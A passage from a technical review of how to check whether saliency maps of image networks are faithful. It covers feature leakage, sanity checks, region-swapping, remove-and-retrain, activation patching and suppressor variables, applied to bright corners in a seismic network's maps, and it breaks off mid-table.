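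The networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost no predictions. Even so, the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. As a control, Shah and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on pictures in which the digit was always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit but not the null block.

The null block had the same content in both experiments, which differed only in whether digits ever appeared in its position. Shah and colleagues call the effect "feature leakage", because the map for one picture highlights places where the signal appears in other pictures. This is natural for a gradient, since a network that has to find a digit in either position must be sensitive to both.

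They prove a version of this for images made of d blocks. The signal is in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, and the other blocks contain only weak noise. They show that a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width and the widest possible margin between the classes can have gradients of equal size in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. With ten blocks, the map would highlight five equally, although only one contains the signal. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern while classifying every test example correctly.

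The problem also affects real photographs. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient size, then retrained networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. When they kept less than 40 percent of each picture, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet.

Leakage is a plausible explanation for the marked region in the bottom right corner of the seismic maps. High-frequency waves travel slowly in soft ground, so the ridge in some training images may end near that corner. A network trained to follow the ridge there would be sensitive to the corner in every image. Counting how often the ridge enters the marked region across the training set would test this. However, the evidence for leakage here concerns gradients, and Score-CAM may behave differently.

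### A marker that is no longer there

Birchfield (2026) reports a similar effect with Grad-CAM in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook with working code. Birchfield says an AI model wrote most of the book. Birchfield trained one small network on ordinary pictures of cats and automobiles, and another on the same pictures with a white 5-by-5 square in the top left corner of every automobile picture, then counted how often each map's brightest point fell inside that square.

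| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy | Gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Marked automobiles | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Marked automobiles | Unmarked | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

A peak placed at random would land in the corner about 2 percent of the time. On unmarked pictures, the second network's Grad-CAM peak landed there 92 percent of the time, although the corner held only ordinary background. Birchfield counts this result as a success for Grad-CAM because the method exposed the shortcut even when the marker was absent.

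That reading is reasonable. During training, a corner without a marker was a reliable sign of a cat, so the network could have been using the marker's absence. But someone who saw only the unmarked pictures would find that the network seemed to focus on an empty corner, and would have to look at the training set to learn why.

The result also needs a check for blank maps. ReLU can turn an entire Grad-CAM map to zero, and NumPy's usual function for finding a maximum then returns the first pixel, in the top left corner, so a blank map would count as a hit. The first network's score of 0 percent suggests that its maps were not blank, but the second network's could still have been blank on some unmarked pictures. Moving the marker to another corner would show whether they were, because blank maps would then count as misses.

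### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can produce different maps because they started from different random weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of each of several networks to measure this effect. For each picture, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by comparing the average map with the spread around it. A ratio below 1 means the differences between copies outweigh what they have in common.

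These are the average ratios for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM at an intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM at the last layer was the steadiest method, but its ratio fell by about half or more at an intermediate layer. This is a problem for finding an onset layer, which depends on intermediate maps. Starting every copy from the same weights helped only a little, raising the ratio for ResNet18's gradients from 0.69 to 0.83 in a separate comparison, so the random order of the training examples evidently matters too.

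Woerl and colleagues found that gradient maps of smaller networks, with one to four convolutional layers, became less stable as depth increased but more stable with extra filters. So the two-layer seismic network's map might look cleaner partly because maps of shallow networks vary less from run to run.

Averaging the maps of n networks multiplies the ratio by √n, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5 times. The average describes what the design tends to learn from the data, but it may not describe any one network, since different copies can rely on different features. Woerl and colleagues therefore say that variation between maps does not make the individual maps wrong.

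### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output layer back toward the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes as the weights are randomized, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

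Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of randomizing the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained network.

In maps made with integrated gradients or the product of input and gradient, the signs of the values became random almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights of several layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying an image by random numbers preserves much of its structure, especially if most of the image is dark.

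In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95 percent accuracy on the training set. These networks could only memorise the labels, and did no better than guessing on test data. Compared with networks trained on the true labels, their gradient maps were substantially different and their Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected.

The same test would be useful for the seismic networks. An investigator could pair each dispersion image with the wrong slice of ground, train the five-layer network until it fits these pairs, and measure the enrichment of the corners. Much higher enrichment than in the original network would make memorisation a more plausible cause of the original's emphasis on the corners. If the enrichment is no higher, bright corners are not a distinctive sign of memorisation.

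Passing the weight test is weak evidence that a map is right, because the test favors noisy methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that maps of pure noise get some of the best scores, since two noise maps have nothing in common. For this reason, *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index and compares maps by the ranking of their pixels and the direction of their local gradients.

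A faithful map can also fail the weight randomisation test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged, and if the lower layers don't respond to part of the image, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should leave that part dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG16 above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant in the maps. They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on the test, was better than several gradient methods at identifying the regions that changed the prediction most when blurred.

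The choice of images matters too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so even a random network's map might highlight the correct area. They placed two photographs side by side, such as photographs of an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the sanity check.

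A dispersion image poses the same difficulty as the digit, because the ridge is both its most visible feature and the expected answer. An investigator can randomise the layers above the one being mapped and recalculate the enrichment of the marked corner, rather than judge the map by its resemblance to the ridge. With a third-layer map, this leaves the activations unchanged and alters only how the later layers use them. If the corner's enrichment stays about the same over several randomisations, the map mostly reflects the activations.

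*AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a network for recognising crop diseases, reports a typical pass on the weight test. Randomising the weights of the final stage and the classifier made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and they no longer matched the leaf. This shows that the original maps depended on learned weights, but it doesn't show that the network used the highlighted areas. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that Grad-CAM passes the weight test yet highlights parts of the picture that their network cannot use.

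### Putting the checks in order

No method is reliable enough to make these checks unnecessary. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on data sets built from logical rules, where they knew which inputs could matter. Every method failed in some cases, and many gave an irrelevant input a score above zero, which is another reason to compare the suspicious region with controls rather than with zero.

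The first four checks below need no retraining, so they are worth doing first. The second adapts the blocked-network experiments to an already trained network. At the layer being mapped, the investigator zeroes everything the region's cells pass to the next layer, then recomputes the map from the original activations. In the last layer of the dense seismic networks, this only requires zeroing the dense layer's weights for the corner cells. The predictions may get worse, but that does not matter for testing the saliency method.

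| Check | Error it can expose | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for blank maps and recalculate the region's share from raw values | Peaks or contrast created by software | That the method itself is sound |
| 2. Cut the region's cells off from later layers; the region should go dark | Emphasis carried over from elsewhere by a shared weight | That every dark area is irrelevant, since HiResCAM passes but blanks too much |
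| 3. Randomise the later layers; the region's enrichment should change | A map that only traces the image or the activations | That the map is faithful, since noise also passes |
| 4. Count how often the signal enters the region in other training images; it should be rare | Feature leakage | That the region is uninformative, since it may hold a different signal |
| 5. Train several copies from new random weights; the emphasis should recur | An accident of one training run | That the emphasis is correct, since a method can repeat the same error |
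| 6. Plant an informative marker and retrain; the map should find it | A method that misses regions the network uses | That the method would find fainter or more diffuse content |

A map that fails a check can still be useful. For example, if the fourth check shows that the signal often enters the region, the network may really be sensitive to that region, but for a harmless reason. If the fifth check fails, the map may still be accurate for the network under investigation.

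*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, and passing all six checks is not sufficient either. A corner that stays bright through all of them probably affects the network in some way, but the predictions may not depend on it. The null block in BlockMNIST was also bright, and blanking it changed almost none of the predictions. The investigator has to change what is in the corner to find out whether the predictions change.

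## Testing whether predictions depend on the region

To measure how much a trained network relies on a region, an investigator changes the region's content, leaves the rest of the image alone and runs the network again. The resulting change in the prediction measures the reliance, and the change in error shows whether that reliance helped. If the region only adds random variation to the output, new content can alter every prediction without raising the average error.

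### Replacing the region's content

The result depends heavily on what replaces the region. For example, a hypothetical network might output r + 2c, where r comes from the ridge of a dispersion image and c is the brightness of a corner. In real images, c always lies between 4.9 and 5.1.

| Replacement for c | Largest possible change in the output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10.2 |
| Random value between 0 and 10 | 10.2 |
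| Average over all images (5.0) | 0.2 |
| Value from another image | 0.4 |

Swapping one real corner for another never changes this output by more than 0.4, so only the value measured with a corner from another image gives the right scale. Filling the corner with zeros or random values measures the response to corners that never occur.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that blanking parts of an image can badly mislead. They ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with 16-by-16 patches blacked out. The predictions soon changed even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once half of each picture was black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. In another test, blanking random patches changed the predictions about as often as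 blanking the patches an explanation method had ranked highest.

Blanking can also hide a network's reliance on the absence of a feature, such as the white square missing from Birchfield's cat pictures. Blacking out the corner of a cat picture would still leave the square missing, but pasting in the corner of a marked automobile picture would show whether the network relied on the square's absence.

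Replacing the region with its training-set average is gentler, but an average is usually smoother than any real region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that a mean or any other fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information and may add some.

Filling a region with fresh noise at least varies the replacement from one run to the next. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) filled 9-by-9 patches with uniformly random values and repeated the process ten times. They reasoned that a patch is highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the prediction score. This is a sensible test of whether a patch contains evidence for a class, but in an empty region the noise adds structure that the network may respond to.

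The best replacement is usually the same region from another image, because both the region and its surroundings then look like training data. The swap breaks the region's link to its surroundings and to the target. It can still leave a visible seam or create an impossible combination, such as a sunlit corner in a night scene. Blending the edges reduces the seam, and averaging the results over several replacement images limits the effect of any unusual one.

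The choice of donors can help distinguish reliance on information about the target from reliance on irrelevant detail. Swapping in the region from a donor with the same target preserves the information the region contains about the target but changes the other details. If such swaps alter the predictions as much as swaps with random donors, the network is probably responding to irrelevant detail or to the seam.

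The investigator should also apply any replacement to a control region of equal size and similar brightness. If both replacements have the same effect on the prediction, that effect probably comes from the act of replacement.

### Noise on handwritten digits

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, compared saliency maps with a noise test on MNIST digits. They trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each in a plain and a modified version. The modified versions adjust each layer's output with a fixed rule based on the Game of Life, a grid simulation in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours.

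Cohen and Gilmore replaced the digit's pixels with uniform noise in each of 1,000 test pictures. Separately, they did the same to an equal number of background pixels. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| | Plain convolutional | Modified convolutional | Plain fully connected | Modified fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.5% |
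| Accuracy with noise on the digit | 74.4% | 60.5% | 94.4% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with noise on the background | 67.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 79.8% |
| Saliency per pixel, digit relative to background | 3 times | 13 times | 2 times | 5 times |

Background noise did more harm than digit noise in the plain convolutional network and the modified fully connected one. The gradient maps suggested the opposite, since in all four networks they gave more weight to the digit than to the background.

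In the modified fully connected network, the fixed rule caused the mismatch. The rule connects the image to the output by a route that has no learned weights and is most sensitive near the pen strokes. When Cohen and Gilmore left this route out of the gradient calculation, the gradient fell from about 0.04 per pixel to almost zero, so the map had shown a sensitivity that the designers built in.

In an untrained copy of the plain convolutional network, saliency per pixel was about 12 times as high on the digit as off it, compared with 3 times after training. The higher saliency on the digit therefore has little to do with what the network learned.

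In both mismatches, the map highlighted the digit, but the greater vulnerability was in the background. The maps of the BlockMNIST networks described earlier did the reverse, highlighting a block that the predictions hardly depended on. A map can therefore either understate or overstate reliance on an empty region.

The noise test also has a weakness. It fills the almost entirely black background of an MNIST picture with grey and white specks that the network never saw in training. The fall to 67.0 percent shows that the network needs a blank background, but not that it gets much information from the background of an ordinary picture. Swapping the outer margins between pictures would change almost nothing, because nearly all the margins are black.

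### Keeping only the region

The reverse test keeps the region and replaces everything else, to check whether the region is enough to produce the prediction. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, stress that sufficiency differs from sensitivity, since a pixel can strongly affect the output even though other pixels contain the same information. Their method searches for a compact set of pixels that preserves a network's output, and fills the rest with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same picture.

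Blanking the surroundings is a poor alternative because a network makes a prediction even for an empty image. Cohen and Gilmore's modified convolutional network assigned a uniform grey image to one class with a probability of 1.00. A confident prediction for an image that is blank except for one corner may therefore not depend on that corner.

A better test is to place the corner in several other images and see whether the predictions move towards the original image's target. If they do, the region strongly influences them. The network may still rely on the region a little if they don't, because the new surroundings provide evidence for a different answer, which can outweigh a weak contribution.

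### Removing the region and retraining

Artefacts from replacing pixels matter less if the network has trained with them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by saliency, replace the top-ranked ones with the average colour, train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. If the saliency method is good, accuracy should fall more than it does with a random ranking.

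Accuracy after pixels are replaced depends heavily on whether the network is retrained. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. Networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5 percent, so the remaining pixels still contained plenty of information. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs.

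However, the retrained network can learn to get the same information from other parts of the input, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the original network ignored the region. *GANMEX* (2020) also distinguishes tests without retraining, which measure a particular network, from ROAR, which is more informative about the key features of the data set.

A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 inputs, given by

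x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive, and a is nonzero for only four of the 16 inputs. All the inputs share the noise η, scaled by the entries of d, and each input also has its own separate noise ε. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the accuracy of a linear model that was already trained fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began to remove the informative inputs.

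Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as a failure of testing without retraining, because it makes useless inputs look important. But the fall correctly shows that the original model relies on those inputs. The model can use them to cancel the shared noise, and removing them disrupts that cancellation. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone.

If the shape of the removed area varies between images, that shape can reveal the answer, as it can for networks trained on the region alone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leakage by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

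Another drawback of retraining is the computation it requires. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of saliency method and removal level. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, which trains a proxy model on images in which each pixel has a 50 percent chance of being masked. Jain and colleagues found that similar training made ResNet-50's predictions much more stable when they removed patches. With either approach, the test examines a network trained for the purpose rather than the original one.

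### Scoring maps layer by layer

Keep-and-retrain (KAR) does the opposite of ROAR. It keeps only the most salient pixels, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. Mundhenk and colleagues explain that both scores are useful because a map can separate the useful half of a picture from the useless half but rank the pixels within the useful half badly. Such a map would score well on ROAR, but KAR would reveal the bad ranking.

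They scored SMOE Scale at five depths of ResNet-50 by setting activations to zero and retraining only the later layers, for 25 passes through the data. For KAR, they kept the most salient 2.5 percent of cells. For ROAR, they kept only the least salient 10 percent, so lower accuracy means a better map. These are the results on ImageNet, with random masks for comparison:

| Depth | KAR: SMOE Scale | KAR: random | ROAR: SMOE Scale | ROAR: random |
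|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6% | 66.4% | 44.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 61.3% | 44.8% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 50.7% | 36.4% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 40.8% | 33.9% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 43.0% | 21.2% | 66.0% |

The ROAR columns show that SMOE Scale identifies uninformative cells well at every depth. It picks out the most informative cells worse than random selection does at the first two depths, and clearly better only at the last two. One likely reason is that the most salient cells in an early layer cluster around a few strong edges, while random cells are spread across the whole picture.

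Mundhenk and colleagues add together the map's advantages over the random mask on the two tests. The total is 19 points at the first depth, 17 at the second, 33 at the third, 36 at the fourth and 65 at the fifth. A dim region in an early SMOE map is therefore probably uninformative for the later layers, but a bright region may be no more useful than a random one.

The last row is further evidence that a bright corner in a deep map may have little to do with the corner's pixels. The activation maps at that depth are only 7 by 7 cells, so 2.5 percent is about one cell. A single random cell was enough to classify 43 percent of the pictures, because a deep cell draws on much of the image.

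The same procedure can test a marked region at one layer. The investigator sets the region's cells to zero, retrains the later layers and compares the result with that for a control region. The filters in the earlier layers stay unchanged, so the network remains closer to the original than it would after full retraining.

### Swapping activations at one layer

An investigator can also change the region's activations inside the trained network, without retraining. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the technique as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages and random noise as other possible replacements. These carry the same risks inside the network as at the input.

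Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the bright corner cells at a seismic network's third layer affect its output. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Run the network on an image and record the predicted velocity at one output pixel, 300 metres per second.
2. Paste in the corner of another image and run the network again. The prediction is now 330, and the investigator saves the third-layer activations.
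3. Run the original image once more, but overwrite the corner cells at the third layer with the saved ones. The prediction is 324.
4. Run the original image again, this time overwriting all the other third-layer cells and leaving the corner cells alone. The prediction is 307.

The bright corner cells transmit 24 of the 30 metres per second, so they affect the output. If the prediction in step 3 had stayed at 300, the cells would not have transmitted the effect of the corner's pixels, and their brightness would need another explanation. The effects in steps 3 and 4 add up to 31 rather than 30 because later layers don't simply add their inputs.

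It is important that the saved activations come from the same image with only the corner changed, because every difference between the two runs' activations then comes from the corner's pixels. Activations from an unrelated image would also include information the cells had picked up from outside the corner.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches. Copying one object's middle-layer activation from a picture of two objects into a picture of one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The receiving location already held an object, so the copied activation must have contained information about the whole picture.

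In the seismic example, overwriting the entire first, third or fifth layer would give exactly 330. In a network without shortcuts between layers, everything passes through every layer, so overwriting a whole layer cannot identify the onset layer. The informative comparison is the share of the effect that passes through the corner cells at each layer. If that share falls from 80 percent at the third layer to 20 percent at the fifth, later layers have moved the corner's influence to other cells.

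The investigator can also overwrite one activation map at a time. Patching works at any scale from whole layers to individual neurons, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. The third layer of the seismic network has 64 filters, so 64 runs per image would show which filters' responses to the corner affect the output. Mixing activations from two runs may create a state that no real image produces, so a small effect from a single filter deserves caution.

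### A protocol for the seismic corners

Crocker and colleagues based their diagnosis of overfitting on saliency maps. A swap test on their five-layer networks would need no new training.

1. Fix a bottom right corner of 80 speeds by 38 frequencies, and leave out images whose ridge enters it.
2. Give each test image the corners of ten other images in turn. Record the average change in predicted velocity and the change in percentage error.
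3. Repeat the swap with a faint control region elsewhere, and with a patch of the same size that contains part of the ridge.
4. Repeat it on training images.
5. Replace the corner with the average corner of the training set.
6. Simulate some of the slices of ground again with the water table at a different depth, and transplant only the new corners. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the prediction is a response to irrelevant detail.

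| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Corner swaps barely change the predictions, but ridge swaps change them a lot | The network does not rely on the corner, and the maps were misleading |
| Corner swaps raise the error about equally on training and test images | The corner helps in a way that recurs across the data |
| Corner swaps raise the error on training images but hardly at all on test images | Noise memorisation |
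| Corner swaps change the predictions on test images but not the average error, and the average corner lowers the error | The corner only adds noise to the predictions |
| New water-table depths change the predictions nearly as much as random donors do | The network responds mainly to detail unrelated to the target |

The second result would not show whether the corner holds real information, reflects a quirk of the simulation, or helps the network subtract noise from the ridge. Only the third result would match the usual meaning of overfitting.

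Running the same swaps on the recommended two-layer network would test the reason for choosing it. If its predictions change as much as those of the five-layer networks, removing layers cleaned up the map without making the predictions depend less on the region.

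## When reliance on an empty region is not overfitting

If swapping an empty corner changes a network's predictions, the network relies on that corner, but it hasn't necessarily memorised noise. The corner may contain a pattern that recurs throughout the data set. It may help the network cancel noise elsewhere in the image. Or a hidden layer may use the corner's cells to hold information from other parts of the image.

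### A real regularity of the data set

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that a network needs to make a confident prediction. They ran this search on images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 1,024 pixels each.

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by setting it to the average over all images, and record the network's confidence in its original prediction.
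2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99 percent.

For three networks, the sets that passed the 99 percent threshold averaged 2.2 to 2.5 percent of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5 percent of pixels to survive the search in each image, set the rest to zero, and measured accuracy on the test images, where guessing would score 10 percent. They also trained new networks on such subsets.

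| Network | Whole images | Same network, selected 5% | Same network, random 5% | New networks trained on selected 5% | New networks trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

People were much less accurate when they saw only the selected pixels. Four volunteers classified 100 pictures with 19.2 percent accuracy when they saw 5 percent of the pixels, 40.0 percent when they saw 30 percent, and 68.2 percent when they saw half. People score about 94 percent on whole pictures.

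Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels that mean nothing to a person. They distinguish it from overfitting because overfitting shows up as lower test accuracy, while these patterns also predict the class on test images.

The retraining result is less conclusive than it looks, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. In both training and test images, the search kept pixels that preserved the first network's prediction. New ResNet20 networks trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9 percent accuracy, which is higher than ResNet20 reaches on whole images. ResNet18 networks trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 reached only 92.5 percent. Accuracy tracked the network that selected the pixels rather than the one trained on them, so the new networks may have learned to infer the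 selecting network's prediction from which pixels remained. Carter and colleagues interpret the same figures as evidence that the patterns are not specific to one architecture. But without retraining, other networks classified one ResNet18's pixel subsets with only 26 to 29 percent accuracy.

The random subsets avoid this problem because no network selected them. They show that a few scattered pixels carry information about the class. But some of those pixels fall on the object, so this result doesn't show that the background alone is informative.

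### Why the pixels gathered at the border

ImageNet pictures are too large for the full search, which would need about 4 billion runs of the network per image. Carter and colleagues instead used gradients to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 percent of a picture's pixels to be 90 percent confident, and these pixels were concentrated along the borders. They traced the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a panda, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light.

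New Inception v3 networks trained on the selected 10 percent of pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for the original network on whole pictures. Networks trained on a random 10 percent reached 64.5 percent, so selecting the pixels added only about 7 points.

The border pattern may also come partly from the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge. Carter and colleagues suspected that the program was breaking ties between pixels in a fixed order. They added a tiny random number to the network's outputs to break ties at random, and repeated the search on 1,000 test pictures. The selected pixels were then concentrated near the centre.

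The gradient-based search also favoured border pixels on CIFAR-10. Carter and colleagues reply that both searches find valid subsets, because the program checks that each one meets the confidence threshold. This is a good defence of the claim that border pixels can be enough for a prediction, but it doesn't show that the network normally relies on them, since one picture can contain many sufficient subsets. In a sample of ImageNet pictures, the gradient-based search often discarded the most salient pixels first, so a pixel can be bright in a saliency map and still be unnecessary.

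Two of the tests described earlier would show whether a suspicious region contains a real regularity. If it does, a network trained on that region alone should beat a constant guess, and swapping the region should raise the original network's error about equally on training and held-out images.

Carter and colleagues tried to discourage overinterpretation with input dropout, which sets a random 20 percent of the pixels to zero in training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.2 percent on clean images but rose from 75.1 to 80.4 percent on artificially corrupted ones. The networks also needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. However, the corruptions include random noise, which resembles dropped pixels, and accuracy fell from 88.9 to 86.3 percent on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected in a similar way to the originals. The networks may have adapted to damaged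 pixels without learning to make better use of the object.

### A region that helps to cancel noise

A blank wall in a photograph shows the colour of the light. A network could use the wall to correct the colour of an object in front of it and so recognise the object more reliably. An input that helps in this way, without being related to the target itself, is a suppressor variable.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example. The target is a signal s, and d is unrelated noise. The network receives two inputs:

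x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ is exactly s. If d is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 when s is 1, and 2 and 3 when s is −1. The second input is the same in both cases, so on its own it cannot help predict s, but without it the first input gives only a noisy estimate of s. The best model gives the two inputs weights of 1 and −1, and a gradient map would show them as equally bright.

An uninformative input can even be the brighter of the two. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case where the inputs share only part of their noise. The target is 1 or −1, the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the noises is c. Up to a scaling factor, the best linear rule is

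output = x₁ − (cσ₁/σ₂) · x₂

The subtracted term is the best linear estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂. With σ₁ = 2, σ₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the weight on x₂ is −2, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is twice as large in magnitude as the gradient with respect to x₁, even though x₂ contains no information about the target.

Suppressors also appear important in tests that remove or replace an input. In the minimal example, replacing x₂ with its average of zero changes the output to s + d, which contains the noise again. Replacing x₂ with its value from another example gives s + d − d′, where d′ is the other example's noise, and the variance of the error is twice as large as with the average. Swapping the corner of an image would therefore raise the error whether the corner was informative or only cancelled noise.

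### Whether suppressors count as important

Researchers disagree about whether a saliency map should highlight a suppressor. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) contrast two definitions of importance. The first counts an input as important if it influences the model's decision. The second, which they favour, also requires the input to be statistically related to the target.

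They argue that people read saliency maps as statements about the world. Suppose a blood marker for a disease has different normal levels in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model would correct for the patient's sex, but a clinician who saw sex highlighted on a map might wrongly conclude that it affects disease risk.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that methods which highlight suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, cannot reliably show whether a model is sound. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's race, the map looks the same whether the model is discriminating or removing the effect of race from other inputs.

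They also acknowledge that a developer may want to know every input a model uses. This is closer to what someone investigating an empty corner needs, because relying on a suppressor has its own risks. If x₂ came to contain unrelated noise e instead of d, the network in the minimal example would output s + d − e, a worse estimate of s than x₁ alone. A map that left out x₂ would not show this weakness.

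The second definition also has trouble with inputs that are informative only in combination. In another example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the three inputs are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. None of the three is related to the label by itself, because the sign of the product depends equally on both factors. Gjølbye and colleagues sensibly treat the first two inputs as informative and only the third as a suppressor, but checking each input separately against the label would not produce this classification.

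### Removing suppressors from the map

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method meant to avoid highlighting suppressors. It builds on an earlier idea for linear models: scoring each input by its covariance with the model's output rather than by its weight. In the minimal example, the output is s. The first input varies with s and gets a positive score, while the second does not and gets zero.

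PatternLocal applies this idea to the neighbourhood of one image. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near that image, using an existing method such as LIME. It then takes real training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image, and scores each feature xⱼ as

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here ỹ is the linear model's output, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable.

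The researchers tested PatternLocal on artificial 64-by-64 images of block shapes against a noisy background. In some sets they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels shared noise with the shape and could act as suppressors. PatternLocal was clearly better than other attribution methods on the two nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it did about as well as, or worse than, two simple edge detectors that don't use the network.

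The researchers also tuned each method's settings using the known positions of the shapes, which nobody has for real data. PatternLocal needs many similar training images whose contents line up. Dispersion images line up because a given pixel represents the same speed and frequency in every image.

PatternLocal would be most useful alongside an ordinary map. A corner that is bright in a gradient map but dark in a PatternLocal map may be a suppressor, since the network is sensitive to the corner but its output does not vary with the corner's content across real images. A corner that only added noise to the output should be bright in both.

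### Could the seismic corners be suppressors?

The corners may cancel noise in the networks of Crocker and colleagues, though nobody has tested this. The noise could come from the water table, whose random depth does not affect the target. If the water table slightly shifts the ridge and also changes the faint areas, the network could use the faint areas to estimate the shift and subtract it. The corners would then improve the predictions even though they contain no information about the target.

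The swap protocol described earlier transplants corners between two simulations of the same ground with different water tables. It would become a test for suppression with two more runs, one that changes everything except the corner and one that uses the whole new image. The table shows what three made-up networks would do if the ridge gave s + d, the corner gave d, and the new water table raised d by 30 metres per second.

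| Network's output | Only the corner changes | Everything except the corner changes | The whole image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge − corner (cancels noise) | −30 | +30 | 0 |
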